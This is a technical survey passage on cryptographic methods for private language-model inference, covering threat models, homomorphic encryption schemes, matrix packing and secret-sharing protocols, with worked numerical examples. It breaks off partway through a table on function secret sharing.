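# Cryptographic methods for private inference and protected model deployment

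## Whose secrets are protected, and from whom

Private inference means running a machine-learning model so that at least one of the parties cannot read the input, the output or the weights (the model's learned numbers). Cryptographers have studied computation on hidden data since the 1980s but have only recently applied it to large language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) found 62 systems for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, all published from 2022 onward. Two related problems use much of the same mathematics: keeping a model's weights secret on someone else's machine, and proving which model produced a given answer.

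### A hospital record in ordinary service

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to a hosted language model and asks for a summary. An encrypted connection protects the record in transit, but the server decrypts it because an ordinary model can compute only on unencrypted data. From then on, the record's privacy depends on contracts and the provider's internal controls.

If the hospital uses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic processes the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer can arrange "zero data retention", under which the company stores neither the prompt nor the response after sending the response. This commitment covers only storage, so the record is still readable in the servers' memory while the model works on it. For health records, Anthropic offers a separate agreement under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which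 relies on access controls, encryption and audit logs and does not require immediate deletion. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026. The company keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests. If an automated safety system flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

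The hospital can also reach Claude models through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS runs its own copy of the model in accounts that the developer, Anthropic, cannot enter, so Anthropic sees no prompts or completions. AWS can see them. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Under an earlier version, from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, the same text went to Anthropic. Access to the text could change within months because no cryptography restricted who could read it.

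### Three parties and five tools

The hospital here is the client, the party with the prompt. The model owner holds the rights to the weights, and the host runs the computation on its machines. On Bedrock, Anthropic is the owner and AWS is the host. Anthropic fills both roles in its own service. In ordinary service, the host can read the prompt, the answer and the weights. The owner can read the prompt and answer if it is also the host, or if the host passes them on. The client sees the prompt and answer but never receives the weights.

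In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for client privacy, under which only the client can read the prompt and the completion, end to end. The standard doesn't cover the model's weights, which the owner has reason to hide from clients who might copy the model and from hosts who might leak it.

Five tools can help protect these secrets. Homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on encrypted data without the key. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result, often by splitting each input into random-looking pieces called secret shares. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can read its internals. Trusted hardware, also called a trusted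 execution environment, is an area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect.

| Tool | Prompt | Answer | Weights | What the secrecy rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, usual setting | Host cannot read it | Host cannot read it; client decrypts it | Host reads them; client does not receive them | A hard mathematical problem |
| Multiparty computation | Host, or any single server, cannot read it | Only the intended recipient reads it | Client cannot read them; nor can any single server, if the owner splits them into shares | Non-collusion where several servers hold shares; usually a hard problem too |
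| Zero-knowledge proof | Host reads it; an outside checker need not | Host reads it | Host reads them; client and checkers cannot | A hard mathematical problem |
| Obfuscation | Host reads it | Host reads it | Neither host nor client can read them | A hard mathematical problem |
| Trusted hardware | Host's operators cannot read it | Host's operators cannot read it | Host's operators cannot read them, if the owner delivers them encrypted | The chip's maker and the physical security of the machine |

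In most work on encrypted inference, the host holds the weights in readable form (see the weights column of the first row). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that computes on encrypted prompts with plaintext weights, and it treats the weights, the architecture, the prompt's length and the running time as public information. This suits a hospital that wants to run an openly published model on rented machines, but it doesn't protect a model owner who wants to keep the weights secret from the host.

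The term "model privacy" can obscure whom the weights are protected from. Das and colleagues use it to mean keeping the weights from the client. Of the 62 systems they cover, 49 protect both input and model, but readers who assume that all 49 also protect the weights from the host will overestimate that protection. When a system does split the weights into shares held by several servers, the matrix products require more resources.

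### What a secure protocol guarantees

Every such claim assumes something about how the parties behave. A semi-honest adversary, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but studies everything it sees. A malicious adversary may do anything, such as send malformed messages, deliberately choose numbers that are supposed to be random, or stop halfway. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties and four resist malicious ones. Das and colleagues could not tell which assumption the remaining three make.

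A model small enough to write on a card shows what the semi-honest guarantee is worth. It has two entries, b₀ and b₁, each a yes or a no: the verdict for a non-smoker and the verdict for a smoker. The hospital holds one bit, σ, for the patient's status. It should learn the matching entry and nothing about the other one, and the host should learn nothing about the patient. Cryptographers call this task oblivious transfer. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, works through a protocol for it:

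1. The host sends the hospital a function f that anyone can compute but only the host can invert.
2. The hospital picks a random x and puts f(x) in position σ. In the other position it puts a random value whose inverse it does not know. It sends both.
3. The host inverts both values. From each inverse it derives one bit that nobody can guess from f's output alone, and it uses the two bits as masks over b₀ and b₁. It sends back both masked entries.
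4. The hospital knows one of the two inverses, so it can lift one mask.

A proof that nothing leaks shows that each party could have produced the whole exchange alone. The host receives two random values, which look the same whichever position the hospital prepared, so a program with no information about the patient can produce such a pair by drawing two random values. The hospital receives two masked bits. A program given only σ and the correct verdict can imitate these by masking the verdict in one position and a zero in the other, because the hospital cannot guess the second mask and so cannot tell that zero from the real entry.

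This is the simulation definition in miniature. Call the client's input x, the host's input y, and the client's result f₁(x, y), where the function is now the one that the parties want to compute. A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and all the messages it receives. The protocol is private against a semi-honest client if an efficient program S, the simulator, exists such that

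S(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view of the client in a real run on (x, y),

and a matching simulator exists for the host. The sign ≈ means that every efficient test tells the two apart with at most a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as the security parameter n grows. A client that could have written the transcript at home has learned nothing from it beyond its own answer. What the client can work out from the answer itself falls outside the guarantee.

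A hospital that cheats can learn the entire model. In step 2, it picks two values it knows and applies f to both, which lets it remove both masks. Lindell points out that the host cannot detect this. The proof is sound, but it covers only a hospital that follows the instructions. Lindell calls such a semi-honest adversary very weak, though he grants that the guarantee can suffice for parties who essentially trust each other and want no record of their inputs left elsewhere. A hospital and a reputable cloud company may fit that description, but a host that an intruder has taken over does not.

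Security against malicious parties needs a different definition, because a cheater may ignore its prescribed input. The definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which both sides give their inputs to an incorruptible third party, who computes the result and returns it. The real protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve in it could also be achieved by some attacker in the imaginary one. The comparison includes the honest party's output, so it rules out tampering with the result as well as spying. A cheater can still submit a false input, because that is also possible in the imaginary protocol. In the two-party version, a cheater may also take its own output and quit before the other side gets anything, because full fairness is in general impossible without an honest majority. Some information about the length of the inputs always leaks.

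Protocols with several servers often also assume that the servers do not collude. If the hospital splits its record into shares for two companies, neither can read it alone, but they can read it immediately by pooling their shares. This would leave no trace in the protocol, so the protection depends on the companies having reasons not to do it, such as separate ownership, competing interests or different jurisdictions. Das and colleagues note that an extra non-colluding helper makes the demanding steps of a transformer more efficient. Two systems with the same reported speed may therefore require quite different amounts of trust.

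### Confidentiality and correctness

A protocol in which nobody sends anything and everyone outputs zero is perfectly private. Lindell's semi-honest definition for deterministic functions therefore requires correctness as well as privacy. Semi-honest parties are assumed to meet this requirement. A dishonest host could run a smaller, cheaper model on the hospital's ciphertexts and return an encrypted answer that decrypts to fluent, plausible text. Encryption alone would not let the hospital detect this. Fan and colleagues exclude such a host from their threat model.

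Zero-knowledge proofs address this second problem. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write the goal as Output = Program(Input), and give the example of a tampered service that answers a medical question by demanding cryptocurrency for a cure. To rule this out, the owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that binds the owner to one model without revealing it. The host then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof system must be complete, meaning that honest proofs pass, and sound, meaning that a cheating host has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. But the party that makes the proof needs all the secret inputs unencrypted, so if the host makes it, the host can read the patient's record. Multiparty computation can keep the record from the host, but it does not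 by itself produce a proof that an outsider could check later.

Confidentiality sometimes depends on correctness. Allen and colleagues imagine a private channel that securely delivers prompts to a program written to forward them to an insurance company. This risk matters most for trusted hardware, where the program inside sees the prompt. Correctness here concerns only the computation. A valid proof shows that a certain model gave a certain answer, such as a diagnosis, but that answer may still be wrong.

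### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most of the engineering in this field is needed because some of their steps are awkward to encrypt. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of similar layers. Llama-3-8B, the openly published model that Fan and colleagues ran on encrypted input, has 32 layers.

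In each layer the model multiplies every token's vector by fixed weight matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Attention then lets tokens draw on one another. The model multiplies a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may look at, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive shares that add up to one:

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

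The result is an average of the values, weighted by these shares. A feed-forward part follows, made up of more fixed matrices with a nonlinear activation function between them that is applied to each number separately. Llama uses SiLU, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Before each of these two parts, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama does this by dividing the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries.

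After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one. It processes the whole prompt at the start, which is called prefill, and then generates one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token passes through all the layers. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Models such as BERT, which classify a text in a single pass, have no decoding stage, and 21 of the 62 systems were tested only on models of that kind. Their timings are of little use for estimating how long it would take to generate a long answer.

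Matrix products, by far the largest part of the work in ordinary inference, consist of additions and multiplications, which homomorphic encryption and secret sharing both handle directly. In the projections, one factor is a fixed weight matrix, which the host can read in the usual encrypted setting. In attention, both factors derive from the prompt, so the host has to multiply one encrypted quantity by another, which takes more computation. Softmax, SiLU and normalization need exponentials, divisions and square roots, and Fan and colleagues had to replace each of these with polynomials or repeated rounds of simple arithmetic. Das and colleagues say this inverts the usual distribution of work, so that the small steps between the matrix products account for most of it. The inversion is not complete. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system's data layout to Llama-3-8B, the main bottleneck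 in the matrix products was converting the model's readable weights into a form that could be multiplied with the ciphertexts.

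## How homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers

The homomorphic schemes behind encrypted language models all hide a number inside a linear equation that is slightly wrong. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, illustrates the underlying puzzle with equations such as

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17).

"Mod 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and ≈ means that the right-hand side may be off by one. The task is to find the secret s from a list of such equations. If the equations were exact, about four would be enough, and Gaussian elimination would give s = (0, 13, 9, 11). But elimination adds multiples of the equations together, so the errors grow until almost no information remains. The best algorithm in Regev's survey takes time exponential in the number of unknowns. Regev introduced the problem in 2005 in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors,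 Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, and proved that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain worst-case lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

### Encrypting and adding

To encrypt a number m, the client picks a random vector a and a small error e and computes

b = (a·s) + Δm + e mod q.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), the secret key is s, and Δ is a scale factor that makes the message m large relative to the error e. To anyone who doesn't know s, b looks random. Anyone who knows s can subtract a·s from b, which leaves Δm + e, then divide by Δ and round to recover m.

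Suppose q = 97, s = (3, 5) and Δ = 10. To encrypt 2, the client draws a = (11, 4) and e = 1. Then a·s = 33 + 20 = 53, and b = 53 + 20 + 1 = 74. To encrypt 3, it draws a = (7, 20) and again e = 1. Then a·s = 121, and b = 121 + 30 + 1 = 152, which is 55 modulo 97. Without knowing s, the host can add the two ciphertexts entry by entry to get a = (18, 24) and b = 129, which is 32 modulo 97. The client decrypts the result by computing 32 − (54 + 120) = −142, which is 52 modulo 97, then dividing by 10 and rounding to get 5.

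The client got 52 instead of 50 because the two errors added up. With Δ = 10, rounding becomes unreliable once the total error reaches 5. The host can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows. If it triples every entry of the first ciphertext, the message 2 becomes 6 and the error 1 becomes 3. Multiplying encrypted numbers by weights the host can read, and summing the results, requires only addition and multiplication by known numbers.

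### Multiplying two encrypted numbers

Without their masks, the two ciphertexts contain 21 and 31, the values of Δm + e for the messages 2 and 3. As ordinary integers these multiply to 651. The scale is now Δ² = 100, so dividing by 10 should give a number near 60. It gives 65.1, which the client would decode as 7, although 2 × 3 = 6. The general formula shows what went wrong:

(Δm₁ + e₁)(Δm₂ + e₂) = Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂.

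Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies each one's error by the other's message. Real schemes use far larger numbers and so can tolerate more error, but their errors grow for the same reason. Fan and Vercauteren write in *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that n successive multiplications in the first generation of schemes increased an error of size E to about E^(2ⁿ). In their own scheme, now called BFV, each multiplication enlarges the error by a roughly constant factor.

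A second difficulty is that multiplication lengthens the ciphertext. The host cannot see 21 or 31, so it multiplies the expressions b₁ − a₁·s and b₂ − a₂·s without knowing s. The result contains products of the secret's entries with one another, and the ciphertext needs an extra part to account for them. Further multiplications would make it longer still. Relinearization returns the ciphertext to its ordinary form. The client supplies an encryption of the squared secret as one of the evaluation keys, the public key material that lets a host compute but not decrypt. The host multiplies the extra part by this key and adds the result to the other parts.

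Naive relinearization would multiply the key's error by a huge random number. Fan and Vercauteren avoid this either by splitting the extra part into small digits or by working temporarily with a larger modulus. They also point out that relinearization requires assuming the scheme stays secure when an attacker sees the square of the secret key masked with that same key.

### Levels and bootstrapping

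After a multiplication, the message has scale Δ² instead of Δ. In CKKS, which Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, the host then divides the whole ciphertext by a number close to Δ and rounds. This operation, called rescaling, shrinks the message, the error and the modulus. With rescaling, the number of bits the modulus needs grows linearly with the number of successive multiplications instead of exponentially.

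The modulus is a product of smaller factors, and each rescaling removes one. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still undergo. Operations at a low level require less computation because fewer factors remain, but a ciphertext at level zero cannot be multiplied further.

Bootstrapping restores the levels. It comes from Gentry's 2009 solution to a problem that Rivest and colleagues posed in 1978, how to compute any function on encrypted data, as Joye (2022) recounts in *SoK*. Decryption is itself a computation, so a host can run it homomorphically. The client provides an encryption of its secret key, and the host evaluates the decryption formula on that encrypted key, treating the noisy ciphertext as a list of known numbers. The output encrypts the same message, and its noise depends only on how complicated the decryption formula is.

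In CKKS bootstrapping, the host raises the modulus again, which leaves an unknown multiple of the old modulus added to the message. The host then removes that multiple with a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. This restores the levels but not any precision already lost, and the approximation adds its own error. Bootstrapping also uses up many levels itself. In the configuration that Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose for *ROSETTA*, a system for encrypted text generation, it takes 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model.

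Designers therefore count levels as carefully as operations. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels in Private Transformer* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) reports that one feed-forward block of the 125-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, took 62.21 seconds to run under encryption. Removing the activation function, and with it a bootstrapping step, cut the time to 14.86 seconds but made the model worse at predicting text.

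### From single numbers to slots

Plain learning with errors is wasteful because every encrypted number comes with a long random vector. Regev describes a remedy that groups these vectors into blocks. The client draws only the first vector of each block, and the rest are shifted copies of it, with the sign changed on entries that wrap around. A block of n equations then takes n random numbers to describe instead of n². This replaces vectors with polynomials that obey the rule Xᴺ = −1, so the random part, the secret, the error and the message each become a polynomial with N coefficients. The fast Fourier transform can multiply these polynomials quickly. The method requires a stronger assumption, because the equations now have a structure that an attacker might exploit. Regev knew of no way to do so but left open the possibility that these structured problems are easier.

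One polynomial can also encode many numbers. To encode a vector in CKKS, the client finds the polynomial whose values at N/2 fixed points are the numbers in the vector, multiplies it by Δ and rounds the coefficients. When the host adds or multiplies two polynomials, it adds or multiplies their values at each of these points, so one operation acts on N/2 numbers at once. Each position is called a slot, and the arrangement of a matrix or vector across the slots is called its packing.

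Garimella and colleagues give N = 2¹⁶ and a modulus of roughly 1,500 bits as typical, which makes 32,768 slots. A fresh ciphertext consists of two polynomials of this size and takes up about 25 megabytes. That is about 750 bytes per number if every slot is full, but the ciphertext is just as large when it holds a single number.

Slot-wise arithmetic cannot move a number from one slot to another, so the host uses a rotation, which shifts the whole vector cyclically. To rotate, the host replaces X with a suitable power Xᵏ, which permutes the points at which the polynomial carries its values. This also changes the key that would decrypt the result, so the host has to convert the ciphertext back to the original key. This conversion, called key switching, requires a separate evaluation key for each shift distance. Relinearization is also a key switch. The tutorial *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic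 Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) ranks rotations and products of two ciphertexts as the most computationally intensive operations after bootstrapping.

Some systems fill the slots with several independent prompts. This reduces the computation per prompt, but as Lim and colleagues point out, it requires either several users to share a key or one user to send many queries together. It therefore doesn't help a hospital waiting for a single summary.

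### Four schemes and what they suit

| Scheme | Contents of one ciphertext | What happens to the noise | Suitable part of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV, BGV | A vector of exact integers | Decryption removes it | Shallow layers with integer weights and inputs |
| CKKS | A vector of approximate real numbers | It stays, as a rounding error | Matrix products; functions of thousands of values at once |
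| TFHE | One small value | Each table lookup resets it | Awkward functions of a few values, such as a reciprocal |

BFV puts the message in the high digits and the error in the low ones, like the toy example above. BGV puts the message in the low digits and makes the error a multiple of a fixed number t, so the client can remove it by taking the remainder modulo t. Both return exact integers as long as the error stays within bounds. Neither gives the host an efficient way to round an intermediate result, which is a serious drawback for a neural network, which multiplies real-valued quantities many times in succession. CryptoNets (Gilad-Bachrach et al., 2016) was an early demonstration of a neural network running on encrypted data. It classified images of handwritten digits and used squaring as its activation function because a square takes only one multiplication.

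CKKS makes rounding easy because it never separates the error from the message. The client gets back a slightly inexact number, as in any floating-point calculation, and Cheon and colleagues prove that CKKS loses at most one more bit of precision than ordinary approximate arithmetic. Most encrypted language models use CKKS for this reason. Its weakness is that it must approximate exponentials and divisions with polynomials and iterations, which use up many levels.

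TFHE computes such functions differently. Its bootstrapping step can apply any function from a table while it refreshes the noise, which is called programmable bootstrapping. The host writes the table into the coefficients of a polynomial, shifts them by the encrypted input without learning how far, and extracts the first one. Yu and colleagues give the example of a table with the entries 6, 7, 3 and 5. If the encrypted input is 2, the shift moves the 3 to the front, and the host gets a fresh encryption of 3. The table can have only as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients, and 2,048 entries give about 11 bits of precision. Each lookup also handles only one value.

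### Switching schemes inside a layer

ROSETTA, presented at the security conference CCS in November 2026, combines CKKS with TFHE. The softmax function shows why this can save time. For a context of 1,024 tokens, it needs 1,024 exponentials, all over a limited range, and the reciprocal of their sum, which can vary widely. CKKS computes all the exponentials at once, using a fairly simple polynomial, but needs a long iterative calculation for the reciprocal. TFHE handles the reciprocal easily but has to compute the exponentials one by one. Yu and colleagues measured 44.1 seconds with both steps in CKKS, 57.9 seconds with both in TFHE, and 22.2 seconds with the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE.

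A single table is too coarse for that reciprocal. A table that splits the range from 0.1 to 2.0 into four equal intervals and stores one value of 1/x for each returns 2.963 for x = 0.22, but the correct value is 4.545. ROSETTA divides the range into unequal segments, with more entries where the function is steep, and stores a straight line for each interval. With two segments of four intervals each, it returns 4.571 for the same x.

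The host cannot tell which interval an encrypted input falls in, and TFHE has no good way to multiply an encrypted slope by an encrypted input. The host therefore evaluates every line using unencrypted slopes, then selects the right result with an encrypted lookup. For 1/x between 0.01 and 10, this method took 4.8 seconds and gave 12.7 bits of precision, while the CKKS iteration took 45.5 seconds and gave 9.8 bits. PEGASUS, an earlier hybrid with a single table, took 0.8 seconds but gave only 5.4 bits.

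The lost precision can worsen the text a model produces. Yu and colleagues took four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, replaced their nonlinear functions with the encrypted counterparts, simulated in ordinary arithmetic, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. PEGASUS's single tables raised perplexity by 116% on average, with increases ranging from 10% for Mistral-7B to 266% for Qwen2-7B. ROSETTA's tables raised it by 1.4%.

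Converting from CKKS to TFHE and back includes all the stages of a CKKS bootstrapping, so switching is worthwhile mainly where the lookup saves many levels or where a bootstrapping was due anyway. ROSETTA treats the decision as a shortest-path problem. Each node in the graph is an operation at one possible level, the edges are weighted by the time needed to compute, bootstrap or convert, and the fastest path determines which functions run in TFHE.

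### An encrypted vector times a readable matrix

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer remains in CKKS, where the host multiplies encrypted vectors by weight matrices. Garimella and colleagues illustrate this with a 4×4 matrix filled row by row with the numbers 1 to 16, and the encrypted vector x = (1, 2, 3, 4).

The obvious method works row by row. The host multiplies x by a row, slot by slot, and then adds the four products. Because they sit in different slots, this takes two rotations per row, or eight in all. The host then multiplies each row's result by a mask of zeros and ones to put it in its proper place, so the method uses two levels.

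The diagonal method avoids sums across slots. The host reads the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edge, and multiplies each diagonal by a shifted copy of x:

| Copy of x | Diagonal | Slot-wise product |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted: (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 6, 11, 16) | (1, 12, 33, 64) |
| Shifted by 1: (2, 3, 4, 1) | (2, 7, 12, 13) | (4, 21, 48, 13) |
| Shifted by 2: (3, 4, 1, 2) | (3, 8, 9, 14) | (9, 32, 9, 28) |
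| Shifted by 3: (4, 1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 10, 15) | (16, 5, 20, 45) |
| Sum | | (30, 70, 110, 150) |

The sum is the correct product. It took three rotations, four multiplications by readable numbers and one level.

The baby-step giant-step method reduces the number of rotations in this example from three to two by reusing a rotated copy of x, and still takes four multiplications. The host rotates x by 1 (the baby step) and keeps both copies. It multiplies the first two diagonals by these copies as before, and the products add up to (5, 33, 81, 77). The host can read the other two diagonals, so it can rearrange them in advance without any encrypted operations. It rotates them back by two places, to (9, 14, 3, 8) and (10, 15, 4, 5), and multiplies them by the same two copies of x. These products add up to (29, 73, 25, 37). The host rotates this sum by 2 (the giant step) to get (25, 37, 29, 73),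 then adds the first sum to get the same result as before, (30, 70, 110, 150).

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For n diagonals, the plain method needs n − 1 rotations and baby-step giant-step needs about 2√n, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 126 rotations instead of 4,095. The number of rotation keys falls in the same way. The baby steps all rotate the same ciphertext, so the host can also compute the work they share just once, which is called hoisting. For the first feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B, Garimella and colleagues counted 24,579 rotations with a packed version of the row method and 272 with baby-step giant-step. This is about a ninetyfold reduction in rotations, but the running time improved by a factor of 13.7 at most.

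### When both factors are encrypted

Attention multiplies two encrypted factors, so the host can no longer rearrange one of them without extra computation, and it must relinearize every product of two ciphertexts.

Garimella and colleagues build the product of two encrypted d × d matrices from columns of the first and rows of the second. In each of d steps, the host uses masks to isolate one column and one row, copies them across the slots by repeated rotation, and multiplies the results. This takes 2d multiplications by masks, d multiplications of ciphertexts, 2d(1 + log₂ d) − 2 rotations and two levels. For 4×4 matrices, that means 8 mask multiplications, 4 ciphertext multiplications and 22 rotations, although the result is a whole matrix rather than one vector. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens, one such product took between 67.2 and 172.2 seconds, depending on the level at which it ran.

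Better packings reduce this computation. The bicyclic encoding that Lim and colleagues describe stores a matrix along a wrapping diagonal, so a 3×4 matrix with entries 1 to 12 becomes (1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10, 3, 8, 9, 2, 7, 12). The host can multiply two matrices in this form with rotations and slot-wise products in a single level. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the attention computations that a transformer layer runs in parallel. It also postpones relinearization, so the host can add up many long ciphertexts and shorten only the sum.

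The two kinds of product have different bottlenecks. Fan and colleagues profiled one layer of Llama-3-8B with 128 tokens, using a data layout they had adapted from an earlier system. Products with unencrypted weights took 36.76 seconds, of which 28.02 went to arranging and encoding the weights, which the layout had split into 425,984 pieces, and 0.70 went to rotations. The products of two ciphertexts, which occur in attention, took 7.34 seconds, of which rotations accounted for 5.52. Attention took less time because its matrices are much smaller than the weight matrices at this prompt length.

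Faster arithmetic alone would not speed up the basic operations much. Garimella and colleagues found that their processor performed only about 0.1 integer operations per byte fetched from memory, so it spent most of its time waiting for data. They conclude that the field needs alternatives to slots. Fan and colleagues discuss, but did not implement, one candidate that writes the numbers directly into the polynomial's coefficients. Multiplying by an unencrypted weight matrix then reduces to a few ordinary matrix multiplications, for which fast software already exists. But the functions between the matrix products still need slots, and converting between the two forms uses up levels.

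## How several parties compute on secret shares

With homomorphic encryption, a host can compute alone, but the computation is heavy. Secure multiparty computation needs only ordinary integer arithmetic on secret shares, but the machines that hold the shares must exchange messages as they compute, which shifts much of the load from the processor to the network.

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. To share the number 7 between two servers, modulo 101, the client picks a random first share, say 60. The second share is then 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Either share alone is uniformly random, so it reveals nothing about the secret. If the servers also hold 90 and 16, which are shares of 5, each server can add its own two shares without communicating. The results, 49 and 64, are shares of 12. The servers can also multiply a shared number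 by a number they both know without communicating. For this reason, Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, treat matrix products with public weights as requiring no communication.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

The product of two shared numbers, (60 + 48)(90 + 16), contains the cross terms 60·16 and 48·90, and neither server knows both factors of either term. Donald Beaver solved this problem in 1991 by preparing a multiplication of random numbers before the real inputs arrive. The servers receive shares of a triple (a, b, c) with c = ab, here (3, 4, 12), and use each triple for only one product.

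To multiply x = 7 by w = 5, the servers first reveal x − a = 4 and w − b = 1 to each other. Since x = a + 4 and w = b + 1, the product is

xw = c + 4b + 1a + 4·1 = 12 + 4·4 + 1·3 + 4·1 = 35.

The numbers 4 and 1 are now public, so each server can compute its share of this sum by itself, and one of them adds the final 4·1:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
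| w | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 80 | 24 | 3 |
| b | 33 | 72 | 4 |
| c | 55 | 58 | 12 |
| x − a, revealed | 81 | 24 | 4 |
| w − b, revealed | 57 | 45 | 1 |
| Share of xw | 69 | 67 | 35 |

Revealing 4 and 1 is safe because a and b are random and nobody knows them. Using the same a to mask a second secret would reveal the difference between the two secrets, because anyone could subtract one masked number from the other.

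To multiply whole matrices X and W, the servers use random matrices A and B and their product C = AB, and reveal X − A and W − B. They exchange one number per matrix entry instead of two per multiplication, which greatly reduces communication when the model processes a long prompt. But during decoding, the model multiplies a single vector by each weight matrix, so the saving disappears because each weight is used in only one product.

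### Fractions and comparisons

Shares are integers, so systems store a real number as an integer multiple of a small fraction. With four fractional bits, that fraction is 1/16, so 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. Their product, 864, has eight fractional bits, so the servers must divide it by 16 to drop four of them. The result is 54, which represents 3.375. Fixed-point multiplication normally requires this step, called truncation.

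The servers cannot divide a shared number by 16 by each dividing its own share. Suppose the modulus is 1,024 and the shares of 864 are 1,000 and 888, which add up to 1,888 and wrap around once. Divided by 16 and rounded down, the shares become 62 and 55, which add up to 117 instead of 54. Apart from a rounding error of one, the excess is 64, which is the modulus divided by 16. The servers must subtract this excess only if the shares wrapped around, and they must do so without either of them learning whether that happened.

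That test is a comparison, which secret sharing handles worst. A shared number is negative if the top bit of the sum of its shares is 1, and a carry from any lower bit can change that bit. The servers therefore have to run a small addition circuit on shared bits. They can compute XOR without communicating, but each AND requires a prepared triple and a message. They can send the messages for independent ANDs in one round, so comparing 64-bit numbers can take about six rounds instead of 64. Softmax usually begins by finding the largest attention score, which for 128 tokens takes seven successive stages of comparisons.

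### Oblivious transfer and garbled circuits

Two parties can make their own triples with oblivious transfer, which the hospital used earlier to fetch one of the host's two entries. Suppose one party holds 7 and the other holds 5, which is 101 in binary. For each bit of the 5, the first party offers a random mask, or the same mask plus 7 times that bit's place value. With masks 20, 50 and 90, the offers modulo 101 are:

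| Place value | Offer for bit 0 | Offer for bit 1 | Bit of 5 | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 50 | 64 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 17 | 1 | 17 |

The receiver adds up its values and gets 94. The sender keeps the negative sum of its masks, which is 42 modulo 101. The two numbers add up to 35 modulo 101, so the parties now hold shares of the product. For a triple of 64-bit numbers, they repeat this for both cross terms, which takes 128 transfers. Fast symmetric encryption can turn a small number of public-key transfers into millions, but the parties still have to exchange a lot of data.

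Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, let two parties evaluate any circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random labels for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the four ciphertexts. The other party receives the labels for the garbler's input bits directly and those for its own bits by oblivious transfer. At each gate, it holds only one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one ciphertext, and it never learns which bit a label stands for.

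Garbled circuits need a constant number of rounds, however deep the circuit is. XOR gates need no table if every pair of labels differs by the same secret offset. But a common construction sends 32 bytes for every AND gate, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes on the order of a thousand AND gates, so each multiplication sends about 32 kilobytes, compared with 16 bytes using a Beaver triple. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways around this for image networks. Chameleon uses secret shares for the matrix products and garbled circuits for the activation functions. XONN retrains the network so that all weights and activations are +1 or −1, which turns every multiplication into an XNOR gate that adds almost no overhead.

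### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing removes most of the conversation from a comparison. Suppose the servers want to know whether a shared number x between 0 and 7 is less than 4. Before the computation, a dealer picks a random mask r, say 3, and writes out the answers for every possible value of x + r modulo 8:

| x + 3 modulo 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
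| Is x less than 4? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Server 1's table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
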